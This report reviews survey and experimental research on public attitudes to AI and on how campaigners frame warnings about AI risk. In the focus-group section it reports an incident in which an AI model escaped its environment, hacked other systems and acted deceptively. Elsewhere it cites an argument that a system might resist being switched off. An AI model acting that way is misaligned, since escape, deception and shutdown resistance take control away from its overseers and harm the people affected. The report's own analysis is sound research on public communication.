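Most Americans are already uneasy about AI. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), conducted in late June, 52% said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share rose from 38% to 52% between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed within two points of that since. Pessimism about jobs is still growing, with 71% in June expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

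Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026*. Of those surveyed, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Over the next 20 years, 40% expected it to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one. People were less pessimistic about its effect on their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one.

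Jobs show a similar gap. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier but far below the 71% who expect fewer jobs overall. The two questions differ, but views of climate change show the same pattern. A campaign that warns of job losses may be telling most readers something they already believe about other people.

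### Worried, but voting on other things

Public concern about AI is high, but voters rank it below most other issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published a month before the November elections, found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, placing it eleventh of 16 issues. The economy came first with 84%. Voters could call any number of issues very important, and the average issue got 51%. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reported at the end of October that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities.

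AI ranks lower when people have to name the most important issues. *What the UK public thinks about AI*, by the research organisation Diffusion, reports that 29% of British adults named the cost of living, 23% immigration, 17% the National Health Service and 11% jobs, while AI was in the low single digits. Diffusion argues that this understates AI's importance, because people encounter AI through insurance prices and job applications without calling it AI. That may be so, but people who worry about bills are not yet asking for AI regulation, and a campaigner would have to persuade them that the two are connected.

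AI divides American parties less than climate change does. Pew Research Center found that 54% of Democratic and 34% of Republican voters called AI very important, a gap of 20 points, compared with 51 points for environment and climate policy. The parties agree more about data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. Among all voters, 61% dislike politicians who support building data centres nearby, and 8% like such politicians. Republican voters also dislike them, by 44% to 14%.

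### Six British mindsets

Diffusion's UK AI Compass is the nearest equivalent of the Six Americas for AI. It uses the same kind of statistical analysis to sort people into segments, which Diffusion calls "mindsets". The sorting is based on how concerned and excited people are about AI, how fast they think it is moving, whether they trust those in charge and who they expect to gain. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults for the Compass in November and December 2025.

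| Mindset | Share of adults | Have used AI tools | Concerned about AI | Trust the government to control AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 81% | 27% | 41% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 83% | 46% | 38% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 82% | 81% | 10% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 44% | 62% | – |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 52% | 97% | 3% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 31% | 83% | – |

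Across Britain, 18% of people trust the government on AI, which implies that about 12% of the Uncertain Middle and the Disengaged Traditionalists combined do. 69% of Britons are concerned about AI and 19% are excited. Britons may not be much more worried than Americans, because Pew's American respondents could say they felt both equally, while only 12% of Britons were in neither group.

The first three mindsets use AI about equally, yet their concern ranges from 27% to 81%. Diffusion concludes that campaigners and companies are wrong to assume that people worry because they don't understand AI. But Diffusion formed the mindsets partly from answers about concern, so the mindsets were bound to differ on it. The more informative result is that the Pragmatic Sceptics, the best-educated mindset, use AI as much as the Market Optimists do. Similarly, Americans under 30 use chatbots more than older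 Americans do and are more likely to expect AI to harm society.

The evidence does not rule out that using AI changes attitudes to it. Across the British sample, 31% of people who had used AI tools were excited about AI, against 11% of those who had not. One survey cannot show whether using AI made people keener or keen people tried it first. Diffusion also says its "literacy index" measures what people actually understand, but its nine questions asked them to rate their own familiarity with AI.

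People with different mindsets agree far more about regulation than about AI itself. Asked to choose, 85% of adults wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 10% preferred voluntary guidelines for industry. Support for stronger laws was at least 94% among Alarmed Populists and Pragmatic Sceptics, and a large majority of Market Optimists also wanted stronger government powers. On a more specific question, 78% of adults wanted the government to be able to investigate, audit and halt risky systems. People in five of the six mindsets expected AI to benefit mainly the wealthy.

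A frame can win agreement from people with opposed politics, as long as it isn't openly partisan. Among Disengaged Traditionalists, 40% intended to vote for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, while 40% of Pragmatic Sceptics intended to vote Green. Among Alarmed Populists, 28% intended to vote Green and 25% Reform.

Alarmed Populists are a good test of Witte's theory of fear. Under it, many of them should have stopped paying attention, because nearly all feel threatened and almost none trust the government to respond. But 57% had signed a petition in the past year and roughly a quarter had contacted their MP, while 45% of the unworried Market Optimists had taken no political action. The petitions may have had nothing to do with AI, but they suggest that distrusting the government is different from believing that action is useless.

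Diffusion's 48 focus-group participants divided less clearly. Its lead researcher judged that 13 thought action on AI was possible and worth demanding, nine had given up, and 26 moved between the two. People also trust some institutions more than the government. Independent regulators had the highest net favourability of any institution in the survey, at +26, so a leaflet asking for an independent regulator will probably seem more credible than one asking people to rely on ministers.

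### Five messages on a dial

Diffusion tested five recorded arguments about AI policy on the same people, in random order. As each recording played, listeners moved a slider between 0 and 100, starting from 50, to show how persuasive they found it, a method called a dial test. Afterwards they gave each argument a considered rating.

| Message | What it called for | Slider after ten seconds | Rating afterwards |
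|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | AI companies to get consent and pay before using people's work | 61.8 | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | Legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 61.4 | 72.7 |
| Workers | A seat at the table for workers and unions | 61.9 | 72.2 |
| Long-term | Safeguards now to keep AI under human control | 53.9 | Above 67.1 |
| Innovation and growth | A flexible, pro-innovation approach with clear rules | 62.5 | 67.1 |

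The best message differed between mindsets. Alarmed Populists (84), Pragmatic Sceptics (83) and the Uncertain Middle (66) rated the copyright message highest. Disengaged Traditionalists apparently preferred the workers message (73), and Market Optimists preferred the innovation and growth message (75).

In Diffusion's view, the structure the winning messages share matters more than their subjects. Each names somebody responsible, describes a concrete harm and offers a remedy. A message with this structure came first in at least four of the six mindsets, which make up 71% of adults.

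On the slider, support for the copyright message rose 11.6 points in the eight seconds around the line "that's not progress; it's robbery". Support for the regulator message rose 11 to 18 points in every mindset as the speaker described the regulator's powers, and the gap between the warmest and coolest mindsets shrank from 8.1 points to 2.7. The regulator result fits the evidence that people respond better to a warning when they also hear what would reduce the danger.

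Five messages are too few to show that structure made the difference, though, because the messages also differed in subject. According to Diffusion, only the innovation and growth message didn't move from shared values to a villain and then to a solution. The long-term message must therefore have had roughly the winning structure, yet it scored lowest while people were listening.

Of the five messages, the long-term one comes closest to warning of catastrophe, and its results are mixed. Its slider finished at 66, the lowest, and focus-group members dismissed the idea of losing control of AI. One thought it was scaremongering, like the fuss before the year 2000, and another said people could pull the plug. But the message recovered once people had time to think, and ended above innovation and growth. Alarmed Populists gave it 77. In a separate comparison, an argument for regulation that warned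 of an AI takeover did slightly better with the most populist mindsets than one about wealth. Diffusion advises campaigners against existential warnings more firmly than these results justify.

The published ratings also allow a rough estimate of what a campaign would gain by sending each mindset its favourite message. The copyright message averaged 75.4 overall. Given the ratings from the three mindsets that liked it best, the other three must have rated it about 72 on average. Two of those three had favourites that scored 75 and 73. Diffusion does not report which message the Hopeful Regulators liked best, but they gave the workers message almost 70. If their favourite scored between 70 and 76, matching would raise the national average by 0.7 to 1.5 points over sending everyone the copyright message. The single message would therefore do nearly as well, and the campaign would not need to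 find out who belongs to which mindset.

Everyone heard all five messages, so there was no control group and the test cannot show whether any message changed opinions. The slider scores are also ambiguous. When the workers message said that global corporations wanted to replace British workers with AI, the Disengaged Traditionalists' scores dropped below 50. Diffusion takes this as dislike of the prospect, but it could equally be dislike of the message. In two later focus groups, five of nine participants objected to the message's patriotic opening, and one of them said Reform would use it better.

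### Dependence on America, competition with China

The Compass included a randomised survey experiment. Diffusion asked a third of the sample how important it was that Britain develop its own AI capabilities. Another third read the same question with the words "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" added, and the rest read it with "before China does" added.

| Mindset | Neutral wording | United States | China |
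|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 31% | 28% | 27% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 34% | 37% | 49% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 17% | 26% | 18% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Alarmed Populists | 23% | 45% | 36% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 28% | 44% | 39% |
| **All adults** | **25%** | **34%** | **32%** |

The figures are the shares who answered "extremely important". Hopeful Regulators responded to the China wording and Alarmed Populists mainly to the America wording. But giving every mindset its best wording would raise the overall share only from about 34% to 37%, because the America wording already works best, or close to it, in the larger mindsets. Some of that gain is probably due to chance. Only about 120 Hopeful Regulators saw each version, so chance alone could just about produce the 12-point gap between the China and America wordings.

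Diffusion warns that naming the wrong country to the wrong audience backfires, citing people who voted Green in 2024. The share who called British AI at least very important fell from 39% with the neutral wording to 31% with the wording that mentioned China. Probably fewer than 60 of them saw each version, which is too few to show that an 8-point fall is real. Their 20-point rise with the American wording is better evidence of a real change. The question was about building AI in Britain, though, so campaigners for caution cannot assume that the same wording would help them.

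### Twenty segments in five countries

The Seismic Foundation took a campaigner's approach and looked for the people most likely to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) describes the foundation's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed themselves between two opposed statements on each of 15 questions. The analysts reduced the answers to a few components and fitted a Gaussian mixture model with 20 groups, a number they chose by BIC.

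They then picked out five of the 20 segments. People in these five were more concerned about some aspect of AI, or thought their jobs were more exposed to it, and were also more willing to take civic action. Trippenbach and colleagues concentrate on two of the five.

Tech-Positive Urbanites, about 20 million people, are well educated and follow the news closely. They use AI avidly and are more likely than average to trust it with their finances or mentoring their children. They are also very worried about their jobs, which are mostly mid-level and white-collar. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. They take part in protests and other civic action much more often than most people in their countries.

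World Guardians, about 31 million people, are somewhat older, better off and socially progressive, and they prefer television news. They feel fairly secure in their own jobs and worry instead about society, including the use of AI in warfare (57%) and politics (54%). They are almost twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations, and they are the segment most likely to say there is too little regulation of AI (60%). They vote and sign petitions in large numbers.

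A campaigner could build two leaflets from these portraits, one about office jobs and one about autonomous weapons and the next generation, but the portraits do not show that either would work. Trippenbach and colleagues call these segments the easiest to mobilise, although the analysts chose them partly because their members already vote, protest and sign petitions. A message's value to a campaign depends on how much it increases what people do. A World Guardian who signs every petition anyway might add less than a Disengaged Traditionalist who signs one for the first time.

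The segments are also small. Twenty groups cover about 10,000 respondents, so the average group has about 500 members, or 100 per country. The analysts gave the five countries equal weight, so Poland shaped the groups as much as the United States did. A segment that looks coherent across all five countries may hardly exist in one of them.

### Beliefs about AI and underlying needs

Neither scheme sorts people by need as Values Modes does. Seismic comes closer because it asked about attitudes to the world at large as well as to AI. Seismic's World Guardians resemble Pioneers, who want to live by their ethics. Its Tech-Positive Urbanites fit none of Rose's groups. Their taste for new technology suggests Prospectors, their protests suggest Pioneers and their fear for their income suggests Settlers. Rose's rules would therefore give a campaigner three different ways to write to them about their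 jobs.

Diffusion estimated each mindset's values from its members' age, education, politics and opinions instead of measuring them. It warns that such background facts usually explain only 5–15% of the differences between individuals, so treating the Disengaged Traditionalists as Settlers because many of them are old and wary would be a guess.

Nobody yet knows how long people stay in any of these segments. Seismic and Diffusion each questioned their samples once, and *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) describes the result as a snapshot. Changes in trust are likely to move people between segments, because Diffusion used trust to sort them. In the United States, Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in 2026, while the share among Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. The presidency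 changed parties between the two surveys, which probably explains both shifts. A British election could likewise turn Hopeful Regulators into Pragmatic Sceptics without changing their views on AI.

The segments may be more useful for deciding where to run a message than how to word it. Two-thirds of Disengaged Traditionalists use Facebook, but only 5% use Reddit, compared with 32% of Pragmatic Sceptics. A campaign could reach both groups with the same copyright advert by running it on both sites.

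Neither organisation compared people who received a message written for their own segment with people who received the best message for everybody. Diffusion's ratings suggest that a trial of this would have to be very large. If matching messages to segments gains one point on a 100-point scale, and answers have a standard deviation of 25, the effect size (Cohen's d) is 0.04. The trial would need almost 20,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

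## What experiments show about messages on AI catastrophe

Studies that measure the appeal of warnings about AI catastrophe give a very different impression from studies that measure their effect. In Diffusion's dial tests, the warning about losing control of AI scored lowest while people listened, but a warning can sound unpersuasive and still change what people believe.

### Picking the best and worst of four

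On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They had written 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), in which each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Each message appeared about 3,540 times.

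The simplest score for a message in such a test is

score = (times picked best − times picked worst) / times shown

Suppose a message appears 3,540 times, and people pick it as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times. Its score is (1,200 − 600) / 3,540 = 0.17. A message that people always picked as best would score 1, and one they picked as best and worst equally often would score 0.

MaxDiff has an advantage over ratings because it forces people to choose, whereas people often rate everything highly. But in every question people pick one best and one worst message, so the 18 scores must average about zero, and some messages will score below zero even if all are excellent. A low score means only that people found the other messages more compelling.

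Of the six message themes Trippenbach and colleagues tested, jobs scored highest, followed by children, and weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst more often than best, and existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's abstract, it came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was last or second-to-last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

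The sampling error in these scores is small. If every choice were independent, a message's score would have a margin of error of about 0.02. But each person saw a message about three times and probably judged it similarly each time, which could widen the margin to about 0.04.

The choice of messages is a bigger source of uncertainty, because three messages cannot represent everything a campaigner might say about a theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled the theme's average from zero to below zero. Three better-written messages about extinction might likewise have raised that theme's average. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that they could test only a few messages, though they found that a message's theme mattered more than its persuasive tactic.

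They attribute the low score for existential risk to its lack of immediate personal stakes. Their results only partly support this explanation. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, although most people of that age have no job to lose. These respondents may have been thinking of their families or the country. Messages about children also ranked second among people without children.

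Jobs may also be a weaker campaign theme than their score suggests. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and they often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility. Someone who says a message about jobs would make them act may mean taking a training course. Choosing a message in a survey is also very different from writing to a legislator.

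### What headlines about extinction do to beliefs

Critics often argue that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American.

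The experiment randomly assigned participants to read five headlines about AI's existential risks, five about its immediate risks, five about its benefits, or none. Each headline came with a short introduction. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

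The table compares people who read about existential risks with people who read nothing.

| Belief | Experiment and scale | Change in average rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
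| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses and adjusted their p-values upwards to account for the number of tests. Without the adjustment, three or four tests would be expected to fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

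The headlines about existential risk made people more likely to think that AI could cause such a catastrophe, raising their ratings by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, as is common on such scales, the effect size (d) is about 0.25, and the average reader of those headlines gave a higher rating than about 60% of people who read none. That is a substantial effect for five headlines, but Hoes and Gilardi measured it straight afterwards and it may have faded.

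If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms would have fallen, but only one of the seven ratings did. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact, perhaps because bias seems minor compared with extinction. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment, and it did not recur in June with more participants. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely.

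*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, argues that one worry about AI tends to add to another. The February experiment supports this, since extinction headlines also raised the belief that AI could cause immediate harm. The June experiment supports it only weakly. The experiments are therefore better evidence that extinction warnings don't reduce other concerns than that they increase them. Gilardi drew the more cautious conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

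*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, points out that the experiments also leave open whether extinction warnings affect funding and regulators' attention. A person can worry about extinction and bias at the same time, but a regulator with 20 inspectors has to decide how many work on each.

Participants were more worried about present harms than existential ones throughout. In the June experiment, they rated present harms as more likely and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the two kinds of harm as similar in impact, which fits the evidence that people's concern hardly grows with the number of victims.

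### Longer warnings, measured before and after

People who hear a long argument may change their minds more than people who see a few headlines. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from comparing the same people before and after the argument, without a control group.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether human-like language changes how people see AI. Most of their 815 American participants read neutral articles, which came in two versions. For example, one version might mention how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to 12 of the 13 outcomes, and the result for the last was inconclusive. Campaigners probably need not worry much about whether they write that an AI system "thinks" or "computes".

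Another group of 97 people read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet, excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. One passage compared AI's future power to that of nuclear weapons. Earlier work by Palm and others had suggested that stressing AI's risks can change opinions, so Hou and colleagues included this group to check that a single sitting could do so.

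After reading the packet, people thought AI's effect on society was less positive and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues reported a Bayes factor of 37 for the change in opinions about safety testing, which means the data are 37 times as likely if opinions changed as if they did not. The factor for AI's effect on society was over 147,000. The evidence on whether people became more worried about losing control of AI, a more relevant question for a catastrophe campaign, was inconclusive. Opinions about AI replacing workers probably did not change.

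The questions about safety testing and loss of control differed between the first and second surveys, and everyone got them in the same order, so some of the drop in confidence may have come from the change in questions. Comparing the Doomsday readers with the people who read neutral articles would have controlled for this, because both groups answered the same surveys, but the published test only measures whether the Doomsday readers' answers changed. The result for AI's effect on society is more reliable because it comes from one question that was the same in both surveys.

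*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of an audience that had chosen to hear the argument that advanced AI could end humanity. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of this risk, and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On 11 March 2026 he gave a 13-minute talk about the book at Harvard University. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

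Participants chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Using the midpoint of each range, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
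|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern suggests that such events change newcomers' minds most, which would make sense because people have more to learn from an argument they haven't heard before. But the numbers of people are very small. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little raised their estimate. The middle ranges are 20 points wide, so nine people moving up by one range would account for the whole 12-point average increase.

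This audience was also far from typical. Its average estimate before the talk was about ten times the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in a 2023 survey, though that survey did not ask researchers to assume that companies proceed unimpeded. People may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. The event shows that a sympathetic audience can become somewhat more convinced, which is useful for recruiting activists, but it does not show how people who would never attend such a talk would respond.

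The weakest design is to ask people how much a text changed them. In a pilot study, Wilson, an advocate of mass public outreach on AI risk, gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI catastrophe. The texts covered experts' concerns, AI systems that take their goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, and a story about gradually losing control. Twenty of the readers were friends and family. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned and about 80% said they had become more supportive of regulation.

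Without a comparison group, these percentages mostly show that people who have just read an alarming text say it alarmed them. Wilson also cites effect sizes of 0.228 for concern and 0.176 for support for regulation as evidence that the texts had a moderate impact. But the measure, Cohen's f, expresses how much the four texts differed from one another, not how much they changed their readers. With 25 readers per text, chance alone would typically produce an f of about 0.18. The story about losing control did best, but the differences between the texts could easily be due to chance.

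### A company head's warning and a real incident

Focus groups can show why people reject a message, but not how many people it would persuade. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups with dial tests in July and August 2026, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risks and ended with proposed regulations.

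In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Both groups supported the script's six policies, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

Between the two rounds, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the company heads' warnings with a plain account of this incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

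This fits Chong and Druckman's idea that a frame works only if people already have the consideration it stresses. In July, many participants had little reason to believe that an AI system might escape control, except the word of people who sell AI, and the incident gave them another.

The comparison between the rounds is not an experiment, because Engagious changed other parts of the script too. It added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Different people attended on different days, and news coverage may have changed the mood. Still, warnings of losing control may do better now than they did in the MaxDiff test and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which both took place before this incident.

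Conservatives also accepted specific measures, such as a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, more readily than "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey any rules, or that the government could enforce them. A script for both audiences could address these doubts without changing its warning.

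Earlier evidence on why people reject warnings of extinction comes from polls that asked several audiences about a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed the statement, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The last three rows come from Kestin and Soares.

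| Audience | Date | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| American public, surveyed by Rethink Priorities | 2023 | 59% |
| American voters, surveyed by YouGov | July 2023 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | About 40% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | March 2026 | 93% before, 96% after |

In the first of these surveys, 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examined their reasons. The most common, mentioned by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other priorities were more important, and many in that group named climate change. That group is about 9% of the public. An extinction message can therefore fail with people who do not dispute the danger but rank other problems above it, and explaining the danger more vividly might not help with them.

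### A definition that calms people

Some communicators want the public to be less afraid of an AI takeover. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises people who campaign about bias and injustice in AI systems. The advice is based on research with 8,255 Americans between 2022 and 2024, of whom 7,867 took part in three waves of survey experiments. The institute also ran a pilot survey, six focus groups and 100 short interviews.

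The FrameWorks Institute recommends defining AI as a computer process "used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data", and adding that AI is not aware or conscious as humans are. In focus groups and interviews, people who had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over seemed reassured by the second statement, and began to talk about AI as a technology that humans control. The institute counts this as a success. It wants people to notice how biased data can lead to unfair policing or health insurance decisions, and it thinks fears of a takeover draw attention away from the people who design and use these systems.

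The evidence for the calming effect is weaker than the total of 8,255 suggests. The survey experiments included a comparison group that read nothing, but the first wave asked about bias, policies and misconceptions, such as the idea that AI can develop a consciousness, and not about fear of a takeover. In the pilot survey of 250 people, everyone read one of five definitions, so there was no comparison group without one. Only 21% said their understanding of AI had changed. The evidence of reassurance comes from the focus groups and interviews, and much of the fieldwork predates the incidents that alarmed Engagious' participants.

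The definition addresses a common misunderstanding, that AI would have to become conscious before it could be dangerous. But people who find the definition reassuring still believe this, and conclude that AI is safe because it isn't conscious. Arguments for catastrophic risk don't require consciousness. For example, Wilson's text on literal goals explains that a system might resist being switched off because it could not finish its task if it were off.

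People who campaign about present harms and people who campaign about catastrophe could therefore disagree about whether the same change in opinion is a gain. In Witte's terms, the definition seems to lower perceived threat and raise efficacy, because people feel that humans can decide how to use AI. A catastrophe campaign would want to raise efficacy without lowering perceived threat. It could say that people build these systems and can require tests of them, without saying that a system cannot get out of control.

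### Why a message can appeal without persuading

The MaxDiff test and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments do not contradict each other. In the MaxDiff test, people see messages about extinction, jobs and children and say which would make them act. The randomised experiments compare people who read about extinction with people who read nothing, and measure what they believe about AI. A warning about extinction can therefore rank below other messages in MaxDiff and still change people's beliefs.

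People may choose a message because they already agree with it. Most Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, so a leaflet saying so will sound right to them and teach them little.

| | Leaflet on jobs | Leaflet on losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Picked as best | 35% | 18% |
| Picked as worst | 15% | 32% |
| MaxDiff score | 0.20 | −0.14 |
| Support for testing without a leaflet, from 0 to 100 | 70 | 70 |
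| Support after reading it | 71 | 73 |
| **Effect** | **1** | **3** |

The jobs leaflet is much more appealing, but the other leaflet has three times the effect. The jobs leaflet could equally have won on both measures, and the campaign could not tell from a MaxDiff score which was the case.

Outside an experiment, a leaflet's appeal also matters, because people can throw it away unread. Suppose a leaflet on jobs raises support by 1 point among its readers, and one on losing control raises it by 3 points. If 20% of households read the first and only 5% read the second, average support rises by 0.20 × 1 = 0.2 points and 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 points respectively, so the more persuasive leaflet has the smaller overall effect. A campaign needs to know both how many people will read a leaflet and how much it will change their views. Researchers who pay people to read a text to the end can't learn how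 many would have chosen to read it.

The positive results for extinction warnings are also narrow. Hoes and Gilardi showed that headlines about existential risk increase the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. But research on climate messages found that changing people's beliefs may not change their support for policies. Engagious' participants supported regulation without accepting that AI could cause a catastrophe, so support may not depend on that belief.

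### The missing comparison

None of these studies randomly assigned people to a message about catastrophe or one about a near harm and then compared what they did to support the same policy. Hoes and Gilardi came closest. In February 2024 they also measured support for a petition for responsible AI development and whether people signed one, and in May they measured support for AI policies. The main text of their article covers only beliefs about what AI could do, how likely that is and how large the impact would be. Their data are public, so other researchers could compare people who read about extinction with those who read about immediate harms. With 3,000 people in four groups of about 750, the comparison could reliably detect a gap of about 7 percentage points in signing if around 30% of people sign.

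A fuller experiment would have four groups. One would read about jobs, one about losing control of AI, and one about jobs and then losing control, as in Engagious' script. The last would read nothing about AI. Every message would end with the same request, such as asking a representative to vote for independent testing. The researchers would measure support for that policy, where AI ranks among other issues, and how many people contact their representative. They would measure these again a month later, and half of each group would also read the other side's reply.

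To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.10 between two of the groups, the researchers would need about 1,570 people per group, or 6,280 in all. If a third of participants drop out before the second survey, they would have to recruit about 9,400, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi did across their three experiments. That would be enough to measure changes in opinion, but letters to representatives are rarer. Distinguishing a message that gets 5% of people to write from one that gets 4% would take about 6,700 people in each group.

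## Should messages about AI risk be tailored?

Campaigners have to word their warnings now, though nobody has yet run an experiment comparing the options. They can lead with near-term harms such as lost jobs, state the fear of extinction plainly, or use real incidents to connect present dangers with future ones. They can also send everybody one message that names who is responsible, or shift the public's attention from catastrophe to questions about power. Leading with near-term harms involves the most tailoring, because office workers and parents worry about different harms.

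### Lead with near harms

Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest case for this approach, in four steps:

1. Democratic governments act on issues with high salience. When the public ignores an issue, officials and lobbyists decide it, and the AI industry has plenty of lobbyists.
2. Talk of extinction doesn't raise salience, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience of anything similar.
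3. Near harms do raise salience, because people can easily picture them happening to their own families.
4. Rules that governments adopt against near harms will also protect people from catastrophic ones.

The claim about extinction is weaker than it looks. Trippenbach and colleagues call it "inferential" because they borrowed the psychology from other subjects and had no experiments on AI. The part about death is the weakest, because large tests of terror management theory have mostly failed to support the theory. Trippenbach and colleagues also accept that *The Day After* moved the public, which they explain by saying that many people in 1983 remembered bombed cities. Nuclear war also kills people, so on their account the obstacle is a lack of experience rather than a fear of death. Experience can change, as it did for the people in Engagious' focus groups who heard that an AI system had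 escaped its closed environment.

They also point out that three years of prominent warnings after ChatGPT came out produced no mass movement, and that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had been talking to a chatbot. This evidence compares a shocking news event with public statements, so it doesn't show that a leaflet about chatbots would do better than a leaflet about extinction. A shocking event involving loss of control might have increased searches too.

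### Do rules against near harms carry over?

A campaigner who fears catastrophe gains little from a law that deals only with other harms, so the argument depends on laws passed for other reasons also applying to catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that lawmakers worried about chatbots and suicide might require safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. These measures would also apply to a system that could cause a catastrophe, and the inspectors would already be in place. As a parallel, the researchers describe how separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into a lasting policy agenda called "the environment". They present this as a way of thinking about the problem, not a prediction.

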